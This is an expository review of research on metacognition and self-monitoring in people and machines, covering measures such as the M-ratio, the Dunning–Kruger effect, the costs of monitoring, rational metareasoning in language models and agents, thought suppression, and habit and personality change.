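Misleading cues, such as the fluency of a response, are harder to remove by averaging. The popularity of an answer is another such cue. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) reports Asher Koriat's finding that people are most confident in the answer that most people choose, whether or not it is correct. On a question that most people get wrong, they may therefore be more confident when they are wrong.

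### Criticisms and newer models

The M-ratio measures how much has been lost but not where. A low value could result from noise, lapses of attention or slips of the finger, and *Reverse engineering of metacognition* argues that only a model of the process that generates confidence can tell them apart. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025), in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, propose such a model. In its simplest form, the evidence behind a confidence rating is:

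w = μ + (1 − α)εₛ + ε_c

Here μ is the true strength of the stimulus, εₛ is the sensory noise that affected the answer, and ε_c is further noise that affects only confidence. The "boost" α runs from 0, when the participant bases her confidence on the same evidence as her answer, to 1, when she rates her confidence as if someone had shown her the correct answer first.

Loss and boost can offset each other. In one simulation, two observers gave high confidence ratings to exactly the same share of their right answers and the same share of their wrong answers, although one had a confidence noise of 0.5 and a boost of 0.2, and the other had a noise of 1.39 and the full boost of 1. Someone with an M-ratio near 1 may therefore lose little, or lose a lot and make up for it with later evidence. Experimenters can distinguish loss from boost by offering more than two levels of confidence or by varying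 the strength of the stimulus, provided that the model of how confidence arises is correct.

The M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′ mainly to remove the influence of skill. In Rahnev's tests, this removed most of that influence and slightly overcorrected. Easier stimuli raised meta-d′ with an effect size of 2.47 but lowered the M-ratio with an effect size of only 0.18. A tendency to report high confidence still inflated the ratio a little, with an effect size of 0.27. None of the other 16 measures was clearly better overall.

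The M-ratio is much less useful for ranking individuals. Rahnev analysed data from 70 people who did the same task on six days. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of their M-ratios from one day to another was 0.16 with 50 trials a day and only 0.42 even with 400. These figures come from a single dataset, but a smaller study by other researchers also found low reliability. A person's M-ratio from a single day is therefore weak evidence of a lasting trait.

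The method also works only for tasks with two kinds of stimulus and two responses, and it assumes that evidence follows bell curves. Fitousi describes alternatives that measure confidence in bits, the units of information theory. Peter Dayan's meta-I is how much knowing someone's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether they were right. It doesn't assume bell curves but is still limited to two choices. Fitousi's own measures also work with more than two. In a face-matching task, the new measures broadly agreed with one another.

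Another objection is that a single number can hide differences between how well people judge what they know and what they don't know. In *I know that I know*, Polyanskaya (2023) reanalysed an experiment in which 48 people learned sequences of syllables, sounds or images, then said whether test sequences were familiar. People were more confident when they were right about sequences they had learned, but for most types of unfamiliar sequence they were more confident when they were wrong. Polyanskaya concludes that metacognition fails when people judge an absence of evidence. However, people also tended to be more confident whenever they said "yes", which is always the wrong answer for an unfamiliar sequence. When she analysed "yes" and "no" answers separately in the test with spoken syllables, people were more confident in correct answers of both kinds. The reversal may therefore be due more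 to a preference for "yes" than to an inability to recognise what they don't know, although for other sounds confidence did not reliably distinguish right from wrong "no" answers.

### Whether the unskilled know that they are unskilled

In a study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, people who scored around the 12th percentile on a test of logical reasoning placed themselves, on average, at the 68th. The best performers slightly underestimated themselves. Kruger and Dunning explained this pattern, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect, by arguing that judging an answer takes the same skills as producing one. People who lack those skills therefore perform badly and cannot tell that they have.

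Sceptics replied that the pattern would appear even if everyone had the same insight into their own performance. If nobody knew their rank and everyone guessed the 60th percentile, a person at the 10th percentile would overestimate their rank by 50 points, and a person at the 90th would underestimate theirs by 30. Luck adds to the effect if researchers use the same test to rank people and to calculate their errors, because an unlucky score makes someone look both less skilled and more overconfident.

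*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the dual burden directly. In the study, 151 students and graduates solved puzzles by choosing which of two shapes completed a 3 × 3 grid. They first solved 48 puzzles, which measured their skill, and then another 90, rating their confidence after each. At the end they estimated their score and their rank among other students. Because skill was measured on separate puzzles, the same bad luck could not both lower a participant's measured skill and increase their apparent overestimation. The classic pattern still appeared, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and overestimation of rank.

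The confidence ratings did not support the usual explanation. Weaker performers had a lower meta-d′, so they were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But their M-ratios were no lower than other people's, and across the group meta-d′ was about equal to d′. Weaker performers were also less confident than strong ones. McIntosh and colleagues then used path analysis, which divides a correlation among its possible routes. The total effect on estimates of rank was −0.54, with −0.69 running through the performance scores and +0.15 through the measures of metacognition. Differences in metacognition therefore slightly weakened the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

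The unskilled do lack self-knowledge, but apparently because they have less information about the puzzles, not because they make worse use of it. Any system, including a language model, that checks its answers using only the evidence that produced them will face this limit. One weakness of the result is that the participants were all university-educated. Another is that, because d′ is the denominator of the M-ratio, errors in measuring it could have hidden a weak link between skill and efficiency. In an earlier study of pointing and memory tasks, McIntosh and colleagues did find poorer insight among poor performers, but there too it contributed little to their overestimation. They also allow for special cases in which someone confidently follows the wrong rule.

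### Whether training helps

If inefficiency comes partly from noise and bad habits, people might be able to reduce it with practice. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, trained 61 adults online over eight sessions of 270 trials. Participants judged which of two images had brighter lines while the computer adjusted the difficulty to keep them at about 75% correct. A control group of 32 earned points for coping with harder images. The other 29 earned points for the accuracy of their confidence:

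score = 1 − (a − p)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability of being right that their rating implied. The four ratings stood for probabilities of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so a participant scored 1 for a right answer with top confidence and 0 for a wrong one.

The trained group's M-ratio rose, and the control group's did not change reliably. Training also improved the trained group's scores on an untrained memory task, which suggests a general skill. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* found that efficiency in different kinds of task is partly related, which makes such transfer plausible. But the memory scores depend on the general level of confidence as well as on efficiency, and Carpenter and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement in M-ratio had transferred to memory.

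The trained group's confidence jumped in the first session, while its M-ratio rose gradually. The scoring rule would encourage such a jump, because someone who was correct 75% of the time would average 0.81 points by always choosing the second-highest confidence rating, but only 0.25 by always choosing the lowest. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the jump may have been strategic, but in their simulations a general rise in confidence lowered the M-ratio, so it could not by itself explain the M-ratio's later improvement.

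In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) called earlier claims of success in metacognitive training premature. In *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, their registered plan for a new experiment, they objected to inconsistencies in the original instructions and problems with the rewards. For instance, the scoring rule treated a rating labelled "very low confidence" as certainty of being wrong, although a pure guess between two images is right half the time. In their own version, they rewarded every session and made the instructions match the scoring. They found moderate evidence that training had no effect.

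Ordinary feedback doesn't seem to help either. In two experiments totaling 518 adults, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) told about half the participants after each trial whether their answer was right. Even after seven days, this feedback had improved neither their perception nor how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But these participants received no score for their confidence, so the experiment by Rouy and colleagues challenges Carpenter's result more directly.

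## What self-monitoring costs

Judging an answer takes time, and it may also use the same mental resources as reaching one. If it does, a person doing two things at once should perform worse and also judge her own performance less accurately. Psychologists test this by giving people a second task while they make decisions and rate their confidence.

### Competition for working memory

In *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) had students judge a faint image while sorting letters in their heads. Each trial began with one letter or four, shown for two seconds, which the students had to put in alphabetical order. Two patches of visual noise then appeared for 33 milliseconds, one of them containing a faint striped pattern. The students chose the side with the stripes, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and then answered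 a question about the sorted letters. If they had seen TMLS, for example, they might be asked whether T was now third, and the correct answer would be no because the sorted string is LMST.

The researchers ran two versions of the experiment and analysed data from 51 students. Dealing with four letters instead of one made the students worse at finding the stripes. It also lowered their meta-d′, from 1.26 to 0.95 in the first version and from 1.25 to 1.03 in the second. But meta-d′ fell roughly in proportion to skill at the task, so the M-ratio, which corrects for that skill, did not change reliably.

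The amount of rearranging had a different effect. Maniscalco and Lau counted how many of the three neighbouring pairs in each four-letter string were already in alphabetical order. They classed strings with two ordered pairs, such as ADBC, as easy and strings with only one, such as TMLS, as hard.

| Letters to sort | d′ (first version, second version) | M-ratio (first version, second version) |
|---|---|---|
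| One | 1.88, 1.96 | 0.74, 0.68 |
| Four, easy | 1.61, 1.59 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Four, hard | 1.63, 1.84 | 0.54, 0.46 |

Students found the stripes about as well with hard strings as with easy ones, but they were worse at judging whether they had got it right. They were less confident when right and more confident when wrong than on the one-letter trials. Maniscalco and Lau suggest that confidence judgements and mental rearranging both depend on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Other researchers had found that disrupting part of this region with magnetic pulses impaired people's metacognition but not their visual judgements.

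These results call for some caution. Students answered the memory questions just as quickly and accurately after hard strings as after easy ones, so there is no independent sign that the hard strings were more demanding. The second version also had only about 50 trials per student for each kind of four-letter string, too few for a precise M-ratio. To check, the researchers pooled everyone's ratings and repeatedly resampled them. The drop from one letter to a hard string vanished or reversed in only 3.9% of the resamples in one version and 2% in the other.

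Other experiments have found no such effect. In *Resilience of perceptual metacognition in a dual-task paradigm*, Konishi, Compain and colleagues (2020) were concerned that people under heavy demands, such as a pilot in a storm, might make more mistakes and also become less able to notice them. They showed 87 people a cloud of dots. Half the dots were white and drifted up or down, and the rest were red or blue. Participants judged the direction of the white dots, or whether there were more red or blue ones, or both, and rated their confidence in each answer. Doing both tasks made their judgements worse but did not lower their M-ratios in any of the four experiments. Two of the experiments paid a bonus for good performance and accurate confidence, and the other two paid a flat fee.

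In *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement*, Dunstone, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) asked visitors to a science centre to compare two patches of dots while remembering two digits and the size of each. The average M-ratio was 0.54 without the memory task and 0.41 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that memory load has no effect, because there were only 24 usable trials in each condition.

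These results conflict less with the alphabetising experiment than they appear to. Neither task required people to rearrange anything in working memory, and Maniscalco and Lau had also found no reliable drop in the M-ratio when students merely had more letters to deal with. *Multitasking costs on metacognition in a triple-task paradigm* did find a loss when people had to follow a moving target, make visual judgements and compare each sound with the one two before it. The sound task requires constant updating of working memory, which fits the pattern, but people were doing so much at once that something other than the updating may have caused the loss.

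The second task may also interfere when it involves thinking about minds. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* reports an experiment in which people's confidence judgements became less accurate when they had to interpret someone else's mental states at the same time. Their performance on a gambling measure, similar to those used to test metacognition in animals, did not get worse. Peter Carruthers, who holds that people understand themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others, would predict this kind of interference. However, any demanding second task might have had the same effect.

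The most recent results are also mixed. In *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026) asked 66 people to report the colour in which a word was printed. Sometimes the word named a different colour, which tempts people to give the wrong answer. On half the trials, participants also had to note the position of a line. Conflict between word and colour lowered d′ but did not reliably lower meta-d′, so the M-ratio rose. It rose because people's answers got worse while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones largely held up, not because that ability improved. Noting the line's position lowered meta-d′. It also lowered the M-ratio when the researchers excluded trials in which only the answer about the line was wrong, but the ratio did not change reliably when they counted those trials as errors.

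In a second experiment, Guzda and colleagues used electrodes on the hands of 47 people to detect partial errors, in which the muscles of the wrong hand become active but the person stops before pressing the button. People were more confident that they had nearly made a mistake when this activity was greater and took longer to correct. On trials with a line, this connection was weaker and metacognitive efficiency was lower. The efficiency results in both experiments come from exploratory analyses, so they need to be repeated before anyone relies on them.

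People notice much of the decline in their own performance even under mental load. Lau, Moulin and Portrat (2023), in *Retrospective judgments of confidence in a complex span task*, asked 34 people to memorise series of six letters while making judgements about digits. When the digit task was harder, the share of letters that people recalled in the right position fell from 66% to 53%. Their average confidence fell slightly less, from 71% to 61%.

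Whether a busy person loses insight into her own mistakes therefore seems to depend on what else she is doing, which suggests competition for a particular mechanism more than a general shortage of mental capacity. *Metacognition is mentally demanding* proposes that people also choose short cuts to avoid the work of monitoring themselves. It points out that researchers developed their models of metacognition from experiments with hundreds of trials and no reward for monitoring well. If the proposal is right, a lack of motivation may explain part of the gap between the usual M-ratio of 0.8 and a ratio of 1.

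### When watching changes the performance

Monitoring an activity can also change it, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Kit Double and Damian Birney reviewed the evidence in 2019 and found that asking people to rate themselves can help or harm their performance, depending on the task and the person. In memory experiments, people who predict whether they will remember each pair of words often recall related pairs better but gain little for unrelated ones. Making a rating may prompt people to think again about how the words are connected, but it may also remind anxious people that they could be wrong.

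Self-observation is more clearly harmful when people attend to a skill they have practised until it is automatic. In 2002 Sian Beilock and colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while paying attention to their swing and saying "stop" at the moment they finished it. They putted less accurately than when they listened for a particular tone, which was also a distraction. In a second experiment, experienced footballers dribbled a ball more slowly with their right foot when they had to keep track of which side of the foot had touched it. The same attention helped them when they used their less practised left foot, as it helped novices.

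One explanation is that practice joins the steps of a movement into a single routine, and attending to a step breaks the routine up again. This fits well with Ericsson and Simon's account of verbal reports, in which automatic steps no longer pass through working memory, so the golfer must bring a step back into working memory to report on it. But the experiment can't show that noticing the swing was enough to spoil it, because the golfers may also have started trying to control the movement once they were attending to it.

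### The energy cost of hard thinking

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. In a 2025 review, Sharna Jamadar and colleagues estimated that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% above its resting level, because most of the energy goes to upkeep and to activity that never stops. A shortage of energy is therefore unlikely to explain why people are reluctant to monitor themselves.

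Hard thinking may have other physical drawbacks. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues gave people either hard or easy versions of memory and attention tasks for most of a working day. By the end, the hard-task group had more of the nerve-signalling chemical glutamate in part of the prefrontal cortex. They were also more likely to choose rewards that came quickly or took little effort. The researchers suggest that the brain limits hard thinking because it has to keep glutamate under control. Their tasks did not separate self-monitoring from other demanding thought, so it is unclear how much of the effect is due to monitoring.

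Other psychologists think the feeling of effort reflects missed opportunities. While a person is using her working memory to check one answer, she cannot use it to find the next one. On this view, checking can have a drawback even if it uses no extra energy, and she needs some way to decide when it is worthwhile.

### The value of one more thought

Computer scientists have a formula for this decision. The value of computation is the expected gain in the quality of a decision from a further step of thought, minus the cost of that step. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea around 1990 for programs that have to act before they have finished thinking. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give it in a form that can be written as:

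VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a′ | b′) − max U(a | b)] − cost(c)

Here b is what the thinker believes now, c is the step of thought she is considering, and b′ is what she would believe after taking it. U(a | b) is the utility she expects from action a, given her beliefs b, and "max" picks out the best available action. She does not know what the step will reveal, so E averages over the possibilities. She should take the step with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise stop thinking and act.

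Suppose a student earns a payoff of 1 for a correct answer, and she thinks answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B 30%. Checking her answer would reduce her payoff by 0.02. Three times in four, the check would raise A's chance to 80%. One time in four, it would lower A's chance to 40%, and she would switch to B, at 60%. Her overall chance of being right if she checks is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, up from 0.70. The check adds 0.05 to her expected payoff before the 0.02 is subtracted, for a net gain of 0.03, so she should make it.

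All of the gain comes from cases where she changes her answer. If she were going to submit A regardless of the check's result, she would be right 70% of the time either way, and the check would be worth −0.02. More accurate self-monitoring has value in this sense only if it can lead to a different action.

Suppose a second check, at the same cost, would raise her chance from 0.75 to 0.76. Its value is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so she should stop if there is no third check to consider. But if the second check made possible a third that would raise her chance to 0.82, the two together would add 0.07 at a cost of 0.04. The exact value of a step can therefore depend on every sequence of steps that might follow it, and a thinker who looks only one step ahead would miss this gain.

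### Deciding whether to decide

So far we have assumed that the student loses nothing by working out these values. Suppose instead that each calculation lowers her payoff by 0.01. Before the first check, she calculates that it is worth 0.03, so she comes out 0.02 ahead. Before the second, she calculates that the check would lose her 0.01, so she skips it. But the calculation has already lost her 0.01, so she is no better off than if she had done the check without calculating.

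A person might avoid a wasteful calculation by first asking whether it is worth making. But answering that question also takes thought, and she could ask whether that thought is worth the effort. If every decision to think required an earlier decision that the thinking was worthwhile, she could never begin.

In practice, people and programs escape this regress by following a rule that they do not evaluate each time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging a whole program by how well it performs on a given machine in a given environment, instead of asking whether each of its steps was the best available. The best program is the one that performs better, on average, than any other the machine could run. Its performance already reflects any time it spends thinking about its own thinking, so that time does not need to be counted separately.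 The best program might do a lot of such thinking or none.

Somebody or something still has to find a good program. Evolution and learning do much of this for animals, and engineers can do it in advance for machines. Frederick Callaway and colleagues described one method in *Learning to Select Computations* (2018). Their program estimates the value of a computation from a few quantities that are easier to calculate, such as the benefit of thinking for exactly one more step and the benefit of knowing everything relevant. It learns from practice how much weight to give each quantity. When it faces a real decision, it only has to combine the quantities using those weights and stop computing when the result falls below zero.

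De Sabbata and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, which often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They scored each chain as:

reward = log p(answer | question, chain) − log p(answer | question) − γ × length

The first two terms measure how much more probable the correct answer becomes after the model writes the chain. The last is a penalty for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The researchers had a model write four chains for each question, retrained it on those that scored above average for that question, and repeated the process. They compared the result with that of a similar method that rewards correct answers but does not penalize length.

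| Model | Method | Accuracy | Average tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Rewards correct answers only | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Also charges for length | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Rewards correct answers only | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Also charges for length | 63.5% | 146 |

The models trained with the length penalty wrote 23% and 32% less and were at least as accurate. The reduction was larger on questions that a model could answer without reasoning than on harder ones. Training shapes when such a model stops, so it doesn't have to calculate the value of writing another sentence each time it answers a new question. The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the scoring required questions with known answers.

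A ready-made rule takes little effort to apply because it ignores most of what might matter in a particular case. The students described earlier, who stopped studying an item when they felt sure of it, followed such a rule. A rule that works in the situations where a person or program acquired it can fail in new ones, and noticing the failure takes further monitoring.

### How hard the ideal choice is

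Finding the best plan for one's own thinking can take an enormous amount of computation, even when the resources each step uses and the benefits it brings are known. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved this for three simplified problems in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003). In the first, a thinker divides her time among several tasks, knowing how much each would benefit from any amount of it. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

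Another of their problems resembles house-hunting. A buyer can investigate only some of the houses on her list before she picks one, and she can use what she has found so far to decide where to look next. Choosing the best way to investigate is at least as hard as the time-sharing problem, even if each house is very simple to evaluate. In the last problem, a thinker has a limited number of tests to work out what state the world is in, like a doctor narrowing down a diagnosis. The general form of this problem is PSPACE-hard, and PSPACE-hard problems are thought to be harder still.

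Conitzer and Sandholm's proofs concern the worst cases and the search for the best possible plan. If most computer scientists are right that P ≠ NP, the proofs rule out a system that always manages its own thinking both perfectly and quickly. They do not show that typical cases are hard, or that a good plan is hard to find when the best one is out of reach. They apply to people as well as machines, since a person dividing an evening among her courses faces the same problem as a program dividing its running time. The difficulty comes from limited time, not from a logical bar to self-knowledge, because unlimited time would remove it. How much computation a system would need to simulate itself exactly is a separate question.

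### The price of monitoring in machines

Engineers can measure what a machine spends on monitoring more directly than psychologists can measure human effort. One way for a language model to estimate its own uncertainty is to answer the same question several times. In a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, a program sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates their semantic entropy:

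H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the probability that falls in group i. If ten equally weighted answers all agree, H is 0. If five give one answer and five another, H is 1 bit, and the model is probably guessing. The method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers also give an H of 0.

Jannik Kossen and colleagues, in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), put the extra computation needed to produce all these answers at five to ten times that of a single answer. They found that a small classifier could predict the entropy from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it produced just one answer. This removed almost all the extra computation, but the predictions were generally less accurate than repeated sampling. Training the classifier still required repeated sampling, so, as with a learned stopping rule,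 most of the computation is done in advance and spread over every later use.

The classifier reads numbers that the model already computes, without changing them. The golfer could not observe her swing in this way. But engineers built and attached the classifier, so it counts as self-monitoring only if it is considered part of the system. To benefit the system, the classifier's output must also affect what happens next, for example by making the model look up a fact before it answers.

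*Thinking Before Thinking*, a 2026 paper by Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta, measured the combined cost of monitoring and control in agents, programs that call a language model many times to carry out a long task. In the researchers' design, some calls act as workers, which do the work itself, such as attempting a proof. The rest form a separate control stage, which reviews the workers' results, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget and assigns the chosen one. The researchers compared this design with an agent that had the same workers but made each control decision in a single call, after rereading its whole history.

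Both agents had the same allowance of calls, and control used part of it. If an agent starts a cycle with b calls left and makes c calls for control and w for work, it has b − c − w left for the next cycle. Deliberation therefore had to improve the work enough to make up for the work it replaced.

With the largest allowances, the agent with the separate control stage scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered three language models and four sets of tasks. The average lead on each set was about four percentage points. Some individual leads were tiny: 65.1% against 64.7% on a set of 507 reasoning problems is a difference of about two problems. With smaller allowances the separate stage could be a burden. On a test that involves rebuilding computer programs, the two agents scored as follows when they used the model Opus 4.8:

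| Allowance | Single-call control | Separate control stage |
|---|---|---|
| 400 calls | 62.7% | 56.6% |
| 1,200 calls | 65.3% | 67.2% |

The agents had equal allowances but did not use them equally. The agent with single-call control often stopped early, and with GPT-5.5 it used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls on the program-rebuilding test. Agents with the separate stage used between 89% and 101% of the allowance (jobs already under way could run slightly over). Part of their lead may come from doing more work. That probably does not explain all of it, because with Opus 4.8 the single-call agent doubled its calls from 376 to 768 and gained less than three points. Early stopping could also count as a failure of the simpler design, since knowing when to stop is part of control.

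The separate control stage also judged the work better in several cases. Dahal and colleagues measured how often a correct solution was rated higher than an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 by chance. For proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own solutions scored 0.55, while the control stage's verdicts scored 0.88. On one set of problems with GPT-5.5, the two scored almost the same. The experiment changed several things at once, including the stages of control, how the agent used its memory and how much history it reread, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from better monitoring.

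This agent also avoids the regress with a built-in rule, which is to run the whole control procedure in every cycle. The control stage makes a rough estimate, in words, of whether a piece of work is worth the resources it would use, but the design includes no check on whether a full round of control is worthwhile when only a few calls remain. This may be one reason the agent did badly on small budgets.

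### Which costs a better design can remove

The clash between monitoring and rearranging letters seems to come from the way the human brain is built. A machine can run its monitor on separate hardware with its own memory, so that neither the monitor nor the task takes resources from the other when its workload is heavy. A program can also copy its internal states and inspect the copy, which avoids the disruption people cause when they attend to a practised skill. It can still do damage if it uses what it finds to interfere with a process that was running well.

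Better design can reduce the other burdens of self-monitoring but not eliminate them. Every reading takes some computation, and reading more parts of a system in more detail takes more. A classifier attached to a model's activations uses far less computation than generating ten extra answers, but it provides only one number about one kind of uncertainty. Design improvements are unlikely to make the best possible schedule of checks easy to compute in every case, though finding a good schedule may take very little computation.

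Self-monitoring takes more work in a system that modifies itself. Training a stopping rule or a classifier in advance saves work only while the system stays much the same. If a model's weights change, the old classifier may misclassify the new activations, so someone, or the system itself, has to test it and perhaps retrain it. The faster a system changes, the less use it gets from each stopping rule or classifier before it needs a new one.

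## How far people can change their own minds

A person who notices a fault in her thinking may still be unable to correct it. The argument from human limits assumes that people find it hard to change how they think, but the difficulty depends on what they are trying to change. Most people can keep a thought out of mind for a few minutes. A new habit usually takes weeks to form, and practising one mental skill rarely improves others.

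### Unwanted thoughts

In the 1980s Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to spend several minutes trying not to think of a white bear, and to signal whenever they did. When these people were later allowed to think about the bear, they thought of it more often than people who had not first tried to suppress the thought. Psychologists call this the rebound effect.

Wegner explained why suppressed thoughts return by proposing two mental processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other watches for the unwanted thought, which takes little effort but keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. If a person is busy, the search falters while the watching continues, and the thought returns. Distractions may also become reminders. Someone who stares at a computer to avoid thinking of a bear may think of the bear the next time she sees the computer.

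Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) combined the results of 31 studies in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A positive figure means that people who suppressed a thought had it more often, or more readily, than people who concentrated on it.

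| When researchers measured the thought | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, with no other task | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with an added mental load | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| After suppression | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

The large negative figure is unsurprising, because the comparison group was trying to think about the bear. The result under mental load is more surprising, because people who were avoiding a thought had it more than people trying to hold on to it. Part of this difference may come from the comparison group, since concentrating on a thought is also harder while doing something else.

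The rebound is the weakest of the three results. When Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they could no longer distinguish the rebound from zero, although they warn that the correction is less reliable when results vary as much as these do. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, calculates that the difference was reversed in 46% of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), found no larger rebound in people with psychiatric diagnoses than in others, though few studies had included them.

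A different kind of experiment suggests that suppression can work. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and try to stop the second from coming to mind. In a later memory test, they recall the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they learned but did not see again before the test. Niczyporuk reports that researchers have replicated this result many times, and that more attempts at suppression produce more forgetting.

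How long the benefit lasts is less certain. In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023), people practised blocking thoughts of particular fears. Just after the training, these fears were less vivid, and the most intense had faded the most. Three months later, the suppressed fears had not rebounded, but they were no more faded than fears people had not practised suppressing.

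### Intentions and habits

Deciding to behave differently often has little effect. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions, for example to exercise, compared with a control group. Intentions changed by an average of d = 0.66, but behaviour by only d = 0.36. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine*, a study from Hong Kong, cites Sheeran's estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so.

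Newer figures are similar. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 109 samples totalling 47,548 people and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. Intentions therefore accounted for about 17% (0.41 squared) of the variation in exercise. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* reports a share of around 30% for health behaviour in general.

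*Beyond the cross-section* (2025) treats the correlation between intention and behavior and the failure rate as two separate ways of defining the gap between them. Someone who doesn't intend to run and never runs strengthens the correlation, but her case is no evidence of whether people can carry out their plans. The failure rate counts only people who meant to act, so it is the better guide to self-change, although it can't distinguish those who tried and failed from those who changed their minds.

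Strong intentions lead to action more reliably than weak ones. They are also more stable and harder to alter, according to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022). Planning when to act also helps. A would-be runner might decide, "If it is seven o'clock on Monday, then I will put on my running shoes." In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such if-then plans and found that they improved people's success in reaching their goals by d = 0.65. Such a plan ties the action to a cue, so the person no longer has to decide at the time.

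With enough repetition, the cue can prompt the action without a plan. In 2010 Phillippa Lally and colleagues followed 96 volunteers who had each chosen something to do every day in the same situation, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. For 84 days the volunteers rated how automatic it felt. The researchers fitted each person's ratings with a curve:

A(t) = a − be^(−ct)

Here A is automaticity on day t, a is its final level, b is how far it rises to reach that level, and c sets how fast it rises. Early repetitions add the most, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted the curve well, the median time to reach 95% of the final level was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254. The longest times are extrapolations, since the study ended after 84 days. The study also had no control group, and many volunteers' ratings did not follow the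 curve closely.

### Strategies and biases

Training can reduce some biases for months. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues had people either watch a video explaining several common biases or play a computer game that let them practise and showed them their mistakes. After this single session, both groups were less biased, both immediately and when tested again two or three months later. The game had the larger effect, which suggests that people gain more from practice and feedback than from explanation alone.

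These tests resembled the training, so they could not show whether people would apply it in other situations. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge published a better test in 2019. They trained 290 graduate students to resist confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Some students trained before solving a business case in one of their courses, and others trained afterwards. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told the students that it was connected to the training. Those who had trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their initial belief. However, timetables rather than random assignment determined who trained first, and the study covered only one bias and one case.

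People can also improve a strategy by thinking about how they decide. Koch cites a 2023 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which systematic reflection helped people adopt more far-sighted strategies. Such a change in how a person chooses affects many later choices.

General mental abilities are harder to improve. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 papers on working-memory training, in which people typically practise recalling longer and longer sequences. The trainees improved at similar memory tasks. But compared with control groups who had spent the time on another activity, they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic.

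Koch suggests using this kind of transfer to work out what a person has changed. Someone who has learned only a particular rule should do better where it applies but learn new tasks the same way as before, whereas someone who has changed their method of learning should progress differently across several new tasks. By this test, working-memory training seems to produce better rules for particular tasks, while the debiasing results hint at a slightly broader change.

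### Personality and beliefs about thinking

People who want to change their personality traits report some success, though traits might seem more fixed than strategies. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) describes a planned trial of a smartphone app that coaches people towards a trait they have chosen. For three months, a chatbot contacted participants twice a day with tasks, feedback and encouragement. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* reports that 1,523 adults took part. The most popular goals were to become less prone to negative emotions, more conscientious or more extraverted.

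In a 2021 trial by Mirjam Stieger and colleagues, people who wanted more of a personality trait reported an increase of d = 0.52 after three months of coaching, and those who wanted less reported a decrease of d = 0.58. People have a reason to report progress after three months of effort, so the researchers also asked their friends, relatives and partners, who noticed increases (d = 0.35) but did not reliably notice decreases. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended. But the control group waited only a month before starting the same programme, so the trial cannot show how much of the later change would have happened anyway.

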